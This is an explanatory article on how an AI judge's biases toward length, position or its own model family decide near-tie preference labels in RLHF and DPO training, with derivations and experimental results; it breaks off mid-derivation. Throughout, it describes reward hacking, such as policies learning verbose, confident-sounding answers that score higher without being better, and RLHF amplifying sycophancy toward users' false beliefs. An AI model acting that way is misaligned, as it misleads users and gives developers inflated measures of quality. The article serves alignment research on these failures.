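# How AI judge biases decide near-tie preference labels, and whether this leads to reward hacking

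## What is a near-tie preference label, and how does it reach the model?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge considered better. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it on many of these labels, which shape how helpful, careful and readable its answers are. The labels originally came from human raters, so the method was named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Increasingly, they come from an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores responses.

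Cost drove much of the change to AI labels. A human label costs roughly a dollar or more and an AI label less than a cent, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In an early direct comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained summarization and dialogue models on each kind of label, and human evaluators showed no significant preference between the results. However, the textbook's rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data.

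A near-tie preference label is the label on a pair of responses that are almost equally good. Quality cannot decide such a label, so it depends on chance or on some other property of the responses that the judge favors. Errors due to chance may cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent bias toward longer or more confident answers may not, and the model in training may learn to produce such answers. How likely that is depends on how the label reaches the model.

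### From prompt to label

Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" The model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses. It generates two responses by sampling words with some randomness, so they differ in wording and sometimes in substance. An AI judge then receives the prompt, both responses and a set of instructions.

Lee and colleagues ended the judge's instructions with "Preferred Response=" and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because judges tend to favor one position over the other. This yields a soft label, such as 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second, but many pipelines record only which response won.

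Other developers have the judge score each response separately and build the pair afterward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used GPT-4o to rate four responses per prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the "chosen" one, and a random pick from those with lower averages became the "rejected" one. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model, describes a judge that scored responses from 1 to 10. The developers told the judge not to mark a response down because the reasoning before it was short, which suggests they expected length to sway the scores.

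### From label to trained model

A label records only that A beat B. To learn from it, developers need a rule that connects wins to scores, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Response A has a score r_A, response B has a score r_B, and

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A should win about 73% of the time. If the gap is only 0.1, A should win 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. The gap is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to B's. When the scores represent true quality, the gap is called the quality gap, d.

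The original method fits a reward model, which scores any single response. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under the formula. The policy then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without a constraint, this process would push the policy toward whatever text scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and a coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and keeps the responses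 varied.

The penalty limits drift, but it applies equally to deserved reward, such as reward for accuracy, and undeserved reward, such as reward for bullet points. For the policy that maximizes this objective, the odds of producing A rather than B equal the starting odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β at 0.1, a score advantage of only 0.1 from either source multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

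Rafailov and colleagues used the same relation to do without a separate reward model. In their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy's own change in probability takes the place of the score. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] ),

where π is the policy's probability for a response and π_ref is the starting model's. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. One detail matters for near ties. At the first step the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair gets the same weight, σ(0) = 1/2. A hair's-breadth win counts as much as a rout.

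Either route can end in reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but what developers meant it to measure rises less, stays flat, or falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of models that learn to write verbose, confident-sounding responses, which score well without being more helpful. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A reward-hacking policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward imperfectly measures what developers wanted. The definition also covers undramatic cases, such as a policy whose answers become 50% longer and score higher without becoming more useful.

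### Near-tie pairs

A near-tie pair consists of two responses whose difference in quality is too small for careful human raters to agree on a winner. In Bradley–Terry terms, d is close to zero. For the prompt about ice, an invented pair might look like this. Response A is short and plain:

Ice is less dense than liquid water. When water freezes, its molecules settle into an open lattice that takes up about 9% more room.

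Response B gives the same explanation at greater length:

Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water. When water freezes, its molecules settle into an open lattice that takes up about 9% more room than the liquid did.

Both answers are correct, but B is more than twice as long, uses bullets and sounds more confident. These are surface features, which can change without affecting quality. Some readers would like B's layout and others would find it padded, so a group of raters could well split evenly.

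*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes tied pairs as responses of very similar quality, which human judges may be less consistent in choosing between. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators picked the better response in each pair and marked how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure." Meta's safety reward model matched the annotators' choices on 94.3% of the clearest safety pairs but only 55.3% of the closest, where guessing would give 50%. Its helpfulness reward model matched them on 80.7% of the clearest helpfulness pairs and 54.7% of the closest.

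Two responses can be equally good and still differ as text, and DPO learns from the difference in text. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO lacks a learning signal when the chosen and rejected responses are very similar. The two ice answers differ in length, layout and tone. A label favoring B pushes the policy toward B's style in all three, because the pair offers little else to learn.

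Near ties become more common as training goes on. Early on, a policy's two attempts at a prompt often differ plainly because one answers the question and the other doesn't. A better policy succeeds on most attempts, and both draw on the same knowledge and habits. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-3.5 twice on the same questions and found the paired answers very similar, occasionally indistinguishable even to humans. At Meta, the share of comparisons that annotators marked "negligibly better / unsure" grew as Llama 2's chat model improved.

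*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the score gap between chosen and rejected responses narrows when one model both writes and judges the responses. Each pair combined the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, which favored wide gaps. Even so, with GPT-4o-mini as an outside scorer, the gap shrank by a factor of nine over the iterations on Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity in the responses after reinforcement learning. Strong models can produce narrow gaps from the start. The *Olmo 3* team (2025) concluded that the models writing their responses were probably "universally too good," which left no meaningful contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and rebuilt the pairs to widen the gap.

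Developers therefore have some choice over how many near ties reach training. Chen and colleagues note that Meta discarded pairs with similar responses when it applied DPO to Llama 3, and that the developers of Qwen2 paired the responses a reward model scored highest and lowest. The number of near ties also depends on the subject. Brocai and Becker (2026) observe in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that close pairs become scarce on some math and coding tasks, where answers are verifiably right or wrong and the competing models differ in skill. Near ties should be common among responses to open-ended prompts when nobody has filtered the data for contrast.

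A careful rater who saw no difference between the two ice answers might report a tie, but the usual process doesn't allow one. Lee and colleagues read the judge's preference only from "1" and "2", and the judge prompt in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) allows only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". The Bradley–Terry model has two outcomes, and DPO in its original form requires a winner and a loser. Scoring each answer separately removes the forced choice but often still produces a winner. Under the Tulu 3 recipe, one extra point on one of the four scales raises an answer's average by 0.25, which is enough to break a tie. In the data set, that pair has the same form as one in which the winner averaged 5 and the loser 1.

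Developers can avoid this. Zheng and colleagues let their judge declare a tie, and they also counted a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the responses. Soft labels can also help by recording that the judge was unsure, but they don't remove its bias. If a judge gives the longer answer 0.55 every time, the labels still consistently favor longer answers.

### The argument in four claims

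One label in favor of the bulleted ice answer would do no harm, but many thousands of them might. Yu, Yao and colleagues raised this concern early in *RLHF-V* (2023), a paper on models that describe images. They split the difference between a preferred response and an inferior one into the behavior people truly prefer, a shallow bias (such as heavier use of certain words) and random variation in wording. They argued that random variation slows learning without biasing it, while fitting the shallow bias can lead to reward hacking. They were writing about human labels, and they used the split to motivate their method without measuring its parts.

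For AI judges and near-tie pairs, the argument comes to four claims:

1. Random errors cancel. Random label noise consists of label errors whose direction is unrelated to any property of the responses. It favors the longer answer about as often as the shorter one, so over many close pairs it should mostly average out.
2. Judge biases have a direction. Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, separate "flipping noise," in which a judge gives different verdicts on identical input, from a systematic preference for a position or for length. Swapping the order of the responses can balance out a taste for the first position. It does nothing about a taste for length, because the longer response stays longer.
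3. These biases decide close pairs. A modest taste for bullets will rarely rescue a wrong answer from a right one, but it can settle the choice between two right ones.
4. Training turns the biases into behavior that amounts to reward hacking. The policy takes on the surface features that won, its measured reward rises, and the quality of its answers does not keep pace.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Judges' biases might vary across prompts and largely cancel out. Developers might filter out so many close pairs that the rest have little effect on the policy. Or a judge might favor length on every pair, clear or close, in which case training on clear pairs could also make the policy favor length.

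## Why does random noise on close pairs mostly average out?

The standard model of random label noise is equivalent to having a judge label every pair and a clerk then reverse some of the labels at random. The clerk never reads the responses, so the reversals cannot favor length, tone or anything else in the text. The model makes it easy to check the claim that random errors cancel.

### What flipping does to a single pair

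Let P be the probability that the original label favors response A. Let ε be the probability that the clerk flips the label, which is the same for every pair and below one half. A can win the final label in two ways: either A won originally and the clerk left the label alone, or A lost and the clerk flipped it. The new probability is

P' = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = P + ε(1 − 2P).

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

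P' − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(P − 1/2).

Because ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive and at most 1, so flipping labels moves P toward 1/2 but never past it. If A was more likely to win than B, it still is, so the ranking stays the same. An exact tie stays at 1/2.

| Pair | P before flips | P' with 20% flips | P' with 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Narrow winner | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
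| Exact tie | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al., 2024) derives this relation for a policy that minimizes the DPO loss exactly. Its Theorem 3.2 gives the distortion as 2ε|P − 1/2|. With a flip rate ε of 20%, that is 0.16 for the clear winner, 0.02 for the narrow one and zero for the tie. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) shows that the same formula holds for reward models, and that anyone who knows ε can invert it to recover the original score gaps.

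Liang and colleagues nevertheless call DPO "not noise-tolerant," because they use a stricter test, under which a loss is noise-tolerant only if noisy and clean labels lead to the same optimal policy. DPO fails this test because it fits the probabilities themselves, so it learns 0.74 from noisy labels where it would have learned 0.90 from clean ones. The policy still prefers the right response, but its confidence drops, and it drops most on clear pairs.

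Liang and colleagues add a loss term whose optimum gives A probability 1 if P is above 1/2 and 0 if it is below. Flips don't change which side of 1/2 a pair falls on, so they don't change this optimum. But the optimum is 1 whether P is 0.51 or 0.99. Liang and colleagues also keep some of the ordinary DPO loss, partly because it yields softer preferences. The added term is risky for near-tie pairs because if a judge's bias toward longer responses moves a tied pair to 0.51, the term's optimum is a policy that prefers the longer response with probability 1.

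Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, studied the wider family to which this term belongs. A symmetric loss ℓ satisfies ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K, where z is the score margin in favor of the labeled winner and K is a constant. With flips, the expected loss on a pair becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

Noise rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same scores still minimize it. The paper proves that, given unlimited data, training with this loss ranks responses correctly despite the noise, and that a correct ranking is enough for the trained policy to earn more true reward than the policy it started from. However, the scores show only which response is better, not by how much.

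In practice, the choice of loss function made only a modest difference. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a data set labeled by GPT-4, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' answers with reference answers. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate by only about five points, from 60.3% to 55.5%, and that of their best symmetric loss from 63.3% to 60.7%.

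### From one pair to ten thousand

A finite set of labels matches these probabilities only approximately. Suppose there are 10,000 tied pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response, and a separate fair coin flip decides each label. A label counts as +1 when the longer response wins and −1 when the shorter one does, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The total, "longer wins" minus "shorter wins," has mean 0 and variance 10,000, so its standard deviation is 100.

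A surplus of 100 means 5,050 wins against 4,950 losses. A model fitted to those labels would learn a preference for length of about 0.02 in log-odds, and chance could just as easily have produced an equal preference for brevity. With a million labels, the standard deviation of the surplus rises to 1,000, but a surplus of that size is a winning share of only 50.05%. The share matters more than the count because training minimizes an average over pairs. A consistent bias toward length would not fade as labels are added, because its surplus grows in proportion to their number.

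Length is only one of many properties that a model can pick up. Among thousands of them, chance will favor a few by much more than one standard deviation, and the small errors add up. That is why the number of parameters appears in the best-known error bound for this problem, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved for a corrected version of DPO called rDPO. For each label, rDPO subtracts a fraction of the loss that the opposite label would have produced, so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. The shortfall in its expected reward, compared with the best policy, is at most of the order

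(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n),

where n is the number of labels. Here d is the number of policy parameters, not the quality gap. The square root is the ordinary cost of learning from a finite sample, and flips multiply it by 1/(1 − 2ε). Since the error falls only with the square root of n, making up for the noise takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is about 2.8 times as many with 20% flips and 25 times as many with 40%.

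The bound assumes a known flip rate, a simplified policy that in effect trains only its last layer, and a starting model whose responses vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature. For full neural networks, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that their error bound does not shrink to zero. The formula is therefore better evidence of how the error from noise grows than of how large that error is in any real model.

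In their experiment, they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, DPO's reviews had an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 with clean labels, and rDPO matched the clean result despite the flipped labels. They had first removed every pair whose true rewards differed by 0.1 or less, so the damage they measured came from clearer pairs, where the distortion formula predicts the most damage.

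Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² in a different way, for models trained for a limited number of steps. In their analysis, more labels are also needed when the model's representations separate preferred from rejected responses poorly. They confirmed the pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements that express particular dispositions. Accuracy held up at higher noise rates for the disposition that the model represented more distinctly.

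### Shuffling cures a taste for position, not a taste for length

Some errors that look systematic turn into random noise once the developers shuffle the order of the responses. Suppose that on tied pairs a judge picks whichever response comes first 60% of the time. If a coin decides the order, the longer response comes first in half the pairs, and its chance of winning is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

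The judge is as biased as before, but its labels no longer carry any information about length. Now suppose the judge picks the longer response 60% of the time, in either position. The same sum becomes 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so shuffling does not reduce the preference for longer responses.

When one response in a pair is better, a judge's bias toward the first position acts much like random label flipping. Suppose the better response leads by 1 in log-odds, and position bias adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. It then wins 88% of the time from the first position and 50% from the second, which averages to 69%. Without the bias, it would win 73% of the time. Randomly flipping about 9% of the labels would have the same effect.

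The order of the responses has to be shuffled before the judge sees the pair. Swapping the responses and the label together in a finished data set changes nothing, because DPO and reward models use only the difference between the two scores. If a pipeline always shows the judge the newer model's response first, a bias toward the first position becomes a bias toward the newer model's style. Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did, also removes the noise that comes from randomly choosing one order.

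Nishimori and colleagues state the argument as a lemma. A judge may err at one rate when the better response comes first and at another when it comes second. Shuffling merges the two into a single symmetric rate, their weighted average. If the better response comes first in 80% of pairs, and the judge errs on none of those and half of the rest, the merged rate is 10%.

The lemma does not cover annotators who always side with GPT-4 over an older model, although the paper offers it as an answer to that case. GPT-4's answers have the same style in either position, so the errors still favor that style after a shuffle. These annotators are also wrong every time the older model gives the better answer, whereas the lemma requires error rates below one half.

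Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. DPO with clean labels reached 63.3% accuracy. Flipping 40% of the labels at random lowered accuracy to 57.0%. Flipping only 10%, chosen by length to create a "shorter is better" bias, lowered it to 51.7%.

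The exact size of that drop may not be reliable, because accuracy recovered to 54.3% when the rate of length-based flips doubled. Still, length-based errors did more harm than random ones at each of the four flip rates tested. The experiment therefore supports the contrast between random and directional errors, but it doesn't show that the contrast matters specifically for near ties, because the flips weren't confined to close pairs.

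*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also argues that standard training does not remove human raters' errors when they share a direction.

### When models memorize the noise

Random label errors average out when a model has to learn rules that hold across many pairs, because the errors follow no such rule. But a large model can also memorize individual pairs. It usually sees only one label for each pair, so if that label is wrong, training on it again reinforces the mistake.

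Liang and colleagues observed this on a summarization task. With 20% of the training labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the summaries from a DPO-trained Mistral-7B to the reference summaries 56.8% of the time after one pass through the data, but only 48.6% after three. The win rate for the full ROPO method, which also filters out suspect labels, rose from 68.8% to 77.8% over the same three passes.

DPO adds to the problem by giving misranked pairs more weight. A pair misranked by a margin of 3 gets a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for a pair ranked correctly by the same margin. Once a model has learned the correct rule, the pairs it appears to misrank most strongly are often mislabeled, as Wang and colleagues point out in their work on unbiased alignment.

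Memorizing wrong labels makes a policy worse, but does not by itself push it in a consistent direction. For example, a policy that memorizes 1,000 wrong labels favoring longer answers and 1,000 favoring shorter ones does not learn from them a general tendency to write longer answers.

### When the noise depends on the pair

The clerk flips every label with the same probability, but real judges make more mistakes on close pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this with simulated teachers, including one that errs more often when the two options are more alike. Labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model also behave this way, because the lower-scored option wins more often as the two scores get closer.

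Noise of this kind still averages out. The derivation above treats each pair separately, so ε can vary between pairs, and every ranking is preserved as long as ε stays below one half. The score gaps are distorted more, because they shrink by different amounts. Im and Li also tested noise that concentrates on close pairs, and accuracy fell much as it did under uniform flips. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a larger test with labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model. Although 33.6% of its 300,000 labels were wrong, the results still followed the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts. The fit was slightly looser, which the paper tentatively attributes to needing more samples for the noise to average out.

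What the derivation cannot do without is symmetry. On any given pair, the clerk must be as likely to reverse a win for the longer response as a win for the shorter one. Suppose instead that the clerk reverses 10% of the longer response's wins and 30% of the shorter one's. On a tied pair, the longer response now wins with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The overall flip rate on tied pairs is still 20%, the same rate that left the tie in the table at exactly 0.50. A developer therefore cannot tell from the noise rate alone whether the errors will cancel.

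This also limits what developers can learn by searching for bad labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for probable label errors, on five preference data sets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels, depending on the data set, and 6.1% in UltraFeedback. A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are good, because Cleanlab compares labels with a model's predictions. A judge that reliably prefers longer answers is easy to predict, so its biased labels may not be flagged.

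Pan and colleagues then built a training method that drops labels that disagree with those of similar examples. On one data set whose training labels they had deliberately corrupted, the method cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. They acknowledge that it may struggle when noise resembles the systematic patterns of clean data. A judge's bias toward longer answers could produce such noise, because it leads the judge to label similar pairs the same way. Those labels would agree with one another, so the method would be unlikely to drop them.

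## What decides the label when quality no longer does?

A judge that favors longer answers errs in a consistent direction, so a model can learn its errors as a rule. One extra term in the Bradley–Terry formula describes such a judge. If response A is better than B by d, and A exceeds B in some surface feature by f, then

P(A wins) = σ(d + b·f).

The feature gap f is measured in standard deviations. For length, f = 1 means A is longer than B by one standard deviation of the length differences in the data set. The bias weight b is how much the judge's log-odds change when f increases by 1 and quality stays the same.

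### The same bias on clear pairs and close ones

Suppose b = 0.5. The table applies this bias to three pairs.

| Pair | d | f | P(A wins), no bias | P(A wins), b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is much better but shorter | 3 | −1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| A is slightly better but shorter | 0.2 | −1 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| A is equally good and longer | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Length bias lowers the much better answer's win rate by three percentage points, but that answer still nearly always wins. The slightly better answer goes from winning slightly more than half the time to slightly less than half. When the answers tie on quality, the judge's preference comes entirely from length. Over 10,000 such ties, the longer response would win about 2,450 more labels than it lost, whereas fair coin flips would typically give one side a surplus of about 100.

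The judge leans toward the worse response when the bias favors that response and b·f is larger than d. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about rankings in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* A model fitted without a bias term scores each response as its quality plus b times its surface feature, so it ranks the worse of two responses higher when the bias favors that response by more than the quality gap.

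### How large is b in practice?

The value 0.5 is an illustration. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fits a similar model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. It estimates a weight of 0.163 per standard deviation of length, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.058 to 0.268. With that weight, the longer response wins 54% of ties, or about 810 more than the shorter one in every 10,000. The paper estimates a larger weight, 0.411, for GPT-4's preference for models from its own family, but reports no interval for it.

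Other judges differ widely. Xu and colleagues tested 15 judges on factual answers with and without added clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. The weight on these clauses was 1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. It was −0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which favored the shorter answers. Each weight is for the presence of the clauses, so it is not on the same scale as a weight per standard deviation.

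Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot separate quality from bias when each response has its own quality score. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every elaborated response and subtracting 0.5 from the bias term b leaves every predicted probability unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data held no information about the split between the two, even when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. The estimates above depend on the assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration, so they are more reliable for comparing judges than as absolute figures.

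Katoch and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving one ability score to each competing model instead of each response. But if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the length weight partly measures quality.

A more direct way to measure b is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions. Since their quality is equal, the verdicts depend only on length and position. Xu and colleagues found that pools of such pairs did identify b, and that larger pools gave more precise estimates. A developer who trains a reward model on ordinary labels doesn't have these matched pairs, and can't tell from the labels that part of the score reflects bias rather than quality.

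*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of formula to predict verdicts on four data sets, with optional terms for length, position and model family. Adding length alone reduced the prediction error by 1% or less, while adding position reduced it by 14–23%. Length therefore explains little of judges' verdicts across all pairs. The 1% figure probably understates length's influence, because the score of a model that usually writes long answers already includes some of the benefit.

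Position bias does not change how much length counts relative to quality if developers average the judge's verdicts over both orders. Liu and colleagues show that this averaging multiplies a judge's sensitivity to quality near a tie by about 1 − D², where D is the judge's probability of picking the first of two equally good responses minus its probability of picking the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its averaged labels keep only 36% of its sensitivity to quality. Across 15 judges, the predicted and observed losses of sensitivity agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. The same algebra applies to length, so a length weight of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.18, and its ratio to the quality weight would stay the same.

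The formula also assumes that twice the length gap has twice the effect, which may not be true. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human raters chose the output of higher intended quality in 64.0% of comparisons with the smallest word-count gaps and 67.1% of those with somewhat larger gaps. The better outputs tended to be longer, but a wider length gap did not significantly raise the chance that raters chose them. This is compatible with raters responding more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is. If AI judges do the same, a slightly longer response would get almost the full length bonus, and near-tie pairs with small length gaps would be more exposed to the bias than the formula suggests.

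### The bias's share of the verdict

A data set contains many pairs, with different values of d and f. Let s_d and s_f be their standard deviations. If quality and the feature are independent, the variance of the judge's log-odds is s_d² + (b·s_f)², and the bias's share of it is

(b·s_f)² / (s_d² + (b·s_f)²).

In the next table, b·s_f stays at 0.5 while the spread of quality narrows. The last column is based on the assumption that both gaps follow a normal distribution centered on zero.

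| s_d | Bias's share of variance | Pairs where the judge leans toward the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 35% |

The judge and its bias are the same in every row, but quality influences the label far less in the last row than in the first.

These shares leave out chance. In the Bradley–Terry model, a verdict behaves as if the judge added a random amount to d + b·f and then picked the response with the advantage. The random amount has a variance of about 3.3, compared with only 0.25 from the bias, so chance affects any one near-tie label more than length does. But chance mostly averages out over many pairs, and the 80% in the last row is a share of the part that doesn't.

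A second assumption in the table is more doubtful: that feature gaps stay the same as quality gaps narrow. Two attempts by the same policy are often similar in length and layout as well as in quality. If s_d and s_f both fall by half, the bias's share does not change, so the argument holds only if quality gaps shrink faster than feature gaps.

### From a biased reward to a changed policy

A reward model fitted to these labels scores a response as r = q + b·x, where q is the response's quality and x is its level of the surface feature. (The gaps d and f are the differences in q and x between two responses.) *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens when a policy trains on a score like this. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's stated belief even when it is false, and its labels come from human raters, but its first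 two theorems apply to any measurable behavior and any reward.

Let g measure the behavior, and let the policy maximize reward with a KL penalty of strength β. Theorem 1 gives the change in the average of g on a prompt as

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses. The formula follows from the multiplier e^(r/β) that training applies to each response's odds. If responses with more of the behavior tend to have larger multipliers, the behavior becomes more common.

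When the penalty is strong, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. Weak enough optimization must therefore increase any behavior whose average covariance with reward is positive (Theorem 2). For a behavior that is either present or absent, the covariance is positive when responses that show it have a higher average reward than responses that don't.

Strong optimization can push a model in the opposite direction from weak optimization. Suppose every longer answer scores 1, while nine in ten shorter answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Longer answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so weak optimization favors length. Strong optimization concentrates on the few answers that score 5, which are short. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample of this form.

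This covariance rule is closely related to the Price equation from biology, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for a single training step. The change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with the factor by which the step multiplies each response's probability, provided the trait of a given response stays fixed. They checked the equation on 15 internal features of a small Qwen model while it trained on math problems. The predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. This confirms the equation for real training steps, but the equation can't forecast a whole run because the multipliers are known only after each step.

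#### Variation in the starting policy

Selection can change how often a behavior appears only if some of the starting policy's responses show it and others don't. For a behavior that is either present or absent in a response, Shapira and colleagues show that the change contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the behavior. This factor is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so under this rule a reward for bullet points cannot make them appear if the policy never uses them.

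A low starting share helps keep a favored feature rare when the penalty β is large, but does little to stop it from spreading when β is small. Suppose bullets add 0.5 to a response's reward and have no other effect. With β at 0.5, training raises the share of responses with bullets to 73% if it starts at 50%, but only to 5% if it starts at 2%. With β at 0.1, training raises it from 2% to 75%.

#### Which label bias produces the reward gap?

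Theorems 1 and 2 take the reward as given. To connect it to the labels, Shapira and colleagues use only mixed pairs, in which one response shows the behavior and the other does not. They convert each pair's win probability into log-odds and average the results. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and labels are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two groups of responses. For pairs of one longer and one shorter response, it would equal the mean quality gap plus b times the mean length gap.

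Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting wins. Suppose longer responses beat shorter ones 60% of the time, except for one in ten that ramble so badly they lose 99% of the time. Longer responses still win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are about −0.09. The reward model then gives them a lower mean score, and weak optimization makes answers shorter. A few heavy losses on clear pairs can outweigh many narrow wins on close ones, so training on the labels of a judge that usually picks the longer response doesn't necessarily make the policy more verbose.

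Real preferences rarely fit the model exactly, so Theorem 5 allows for error. If win probabilities on mixed pairs stay between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's average error in those probabilities is ε, a positive reward gap is guaranteed once the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the threshold is 0.22. If quality is equal and the average length gap is one standard deviation, a length bias of 0.5 would exceed the threshold, but the 0.163 that Katoch and colleagues measured would not. A bias below the threshold can still produce a gap.

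#### The test on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and behavior on factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken belief or a challenge. One kind of prompt ended with a wrong answer and the words "but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to agree with the user and 64 under an instruction to correct the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

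They then split the prompts by the sign of this tilt and applied best-of-N selection, which samples N responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose with N where the tilt favored agreement and fell where it favored correction, as the covariance rule predicts. The same policy was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

The experiment is better evidence that reward affects behavior than that labels affect reward, because it started with trained reward models and did not vary the bias in their training labels. The two instructions may also have produced differences in tone, such as more encouragement or less hedging, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length. Part of the measured preference for agreement may therefore be a preference for these surface features.

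Shapira and colleagues read their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or from models, which could avoid human annotators' biases. But under their theorems, model feedback gives no protection if the model has biases of its own, because the covariance is the same whoever supplied the labels.

### How far the feature moves compared with quality

The covariance rule also shows how a policy divides its movement between quality and a surface feature. Suppose q and x are independent among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, and the reward is q + b·x. Then the approximate changes are

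- in quality: Cov(q, r)/β = Var(q)/β
- in the feature: Cov(x, r)/β = b·Var(x)/β

Dividing each change by its own standard deviation gives s_q/β for quality and b·s_x/β for the feature. The feature's drift relative to quality's is therefore b·s_x/s_q. A gap between two independent responses has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single response, for quality and feature alike, so in terms of pairs the ratio is

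b·s_f / s_d.

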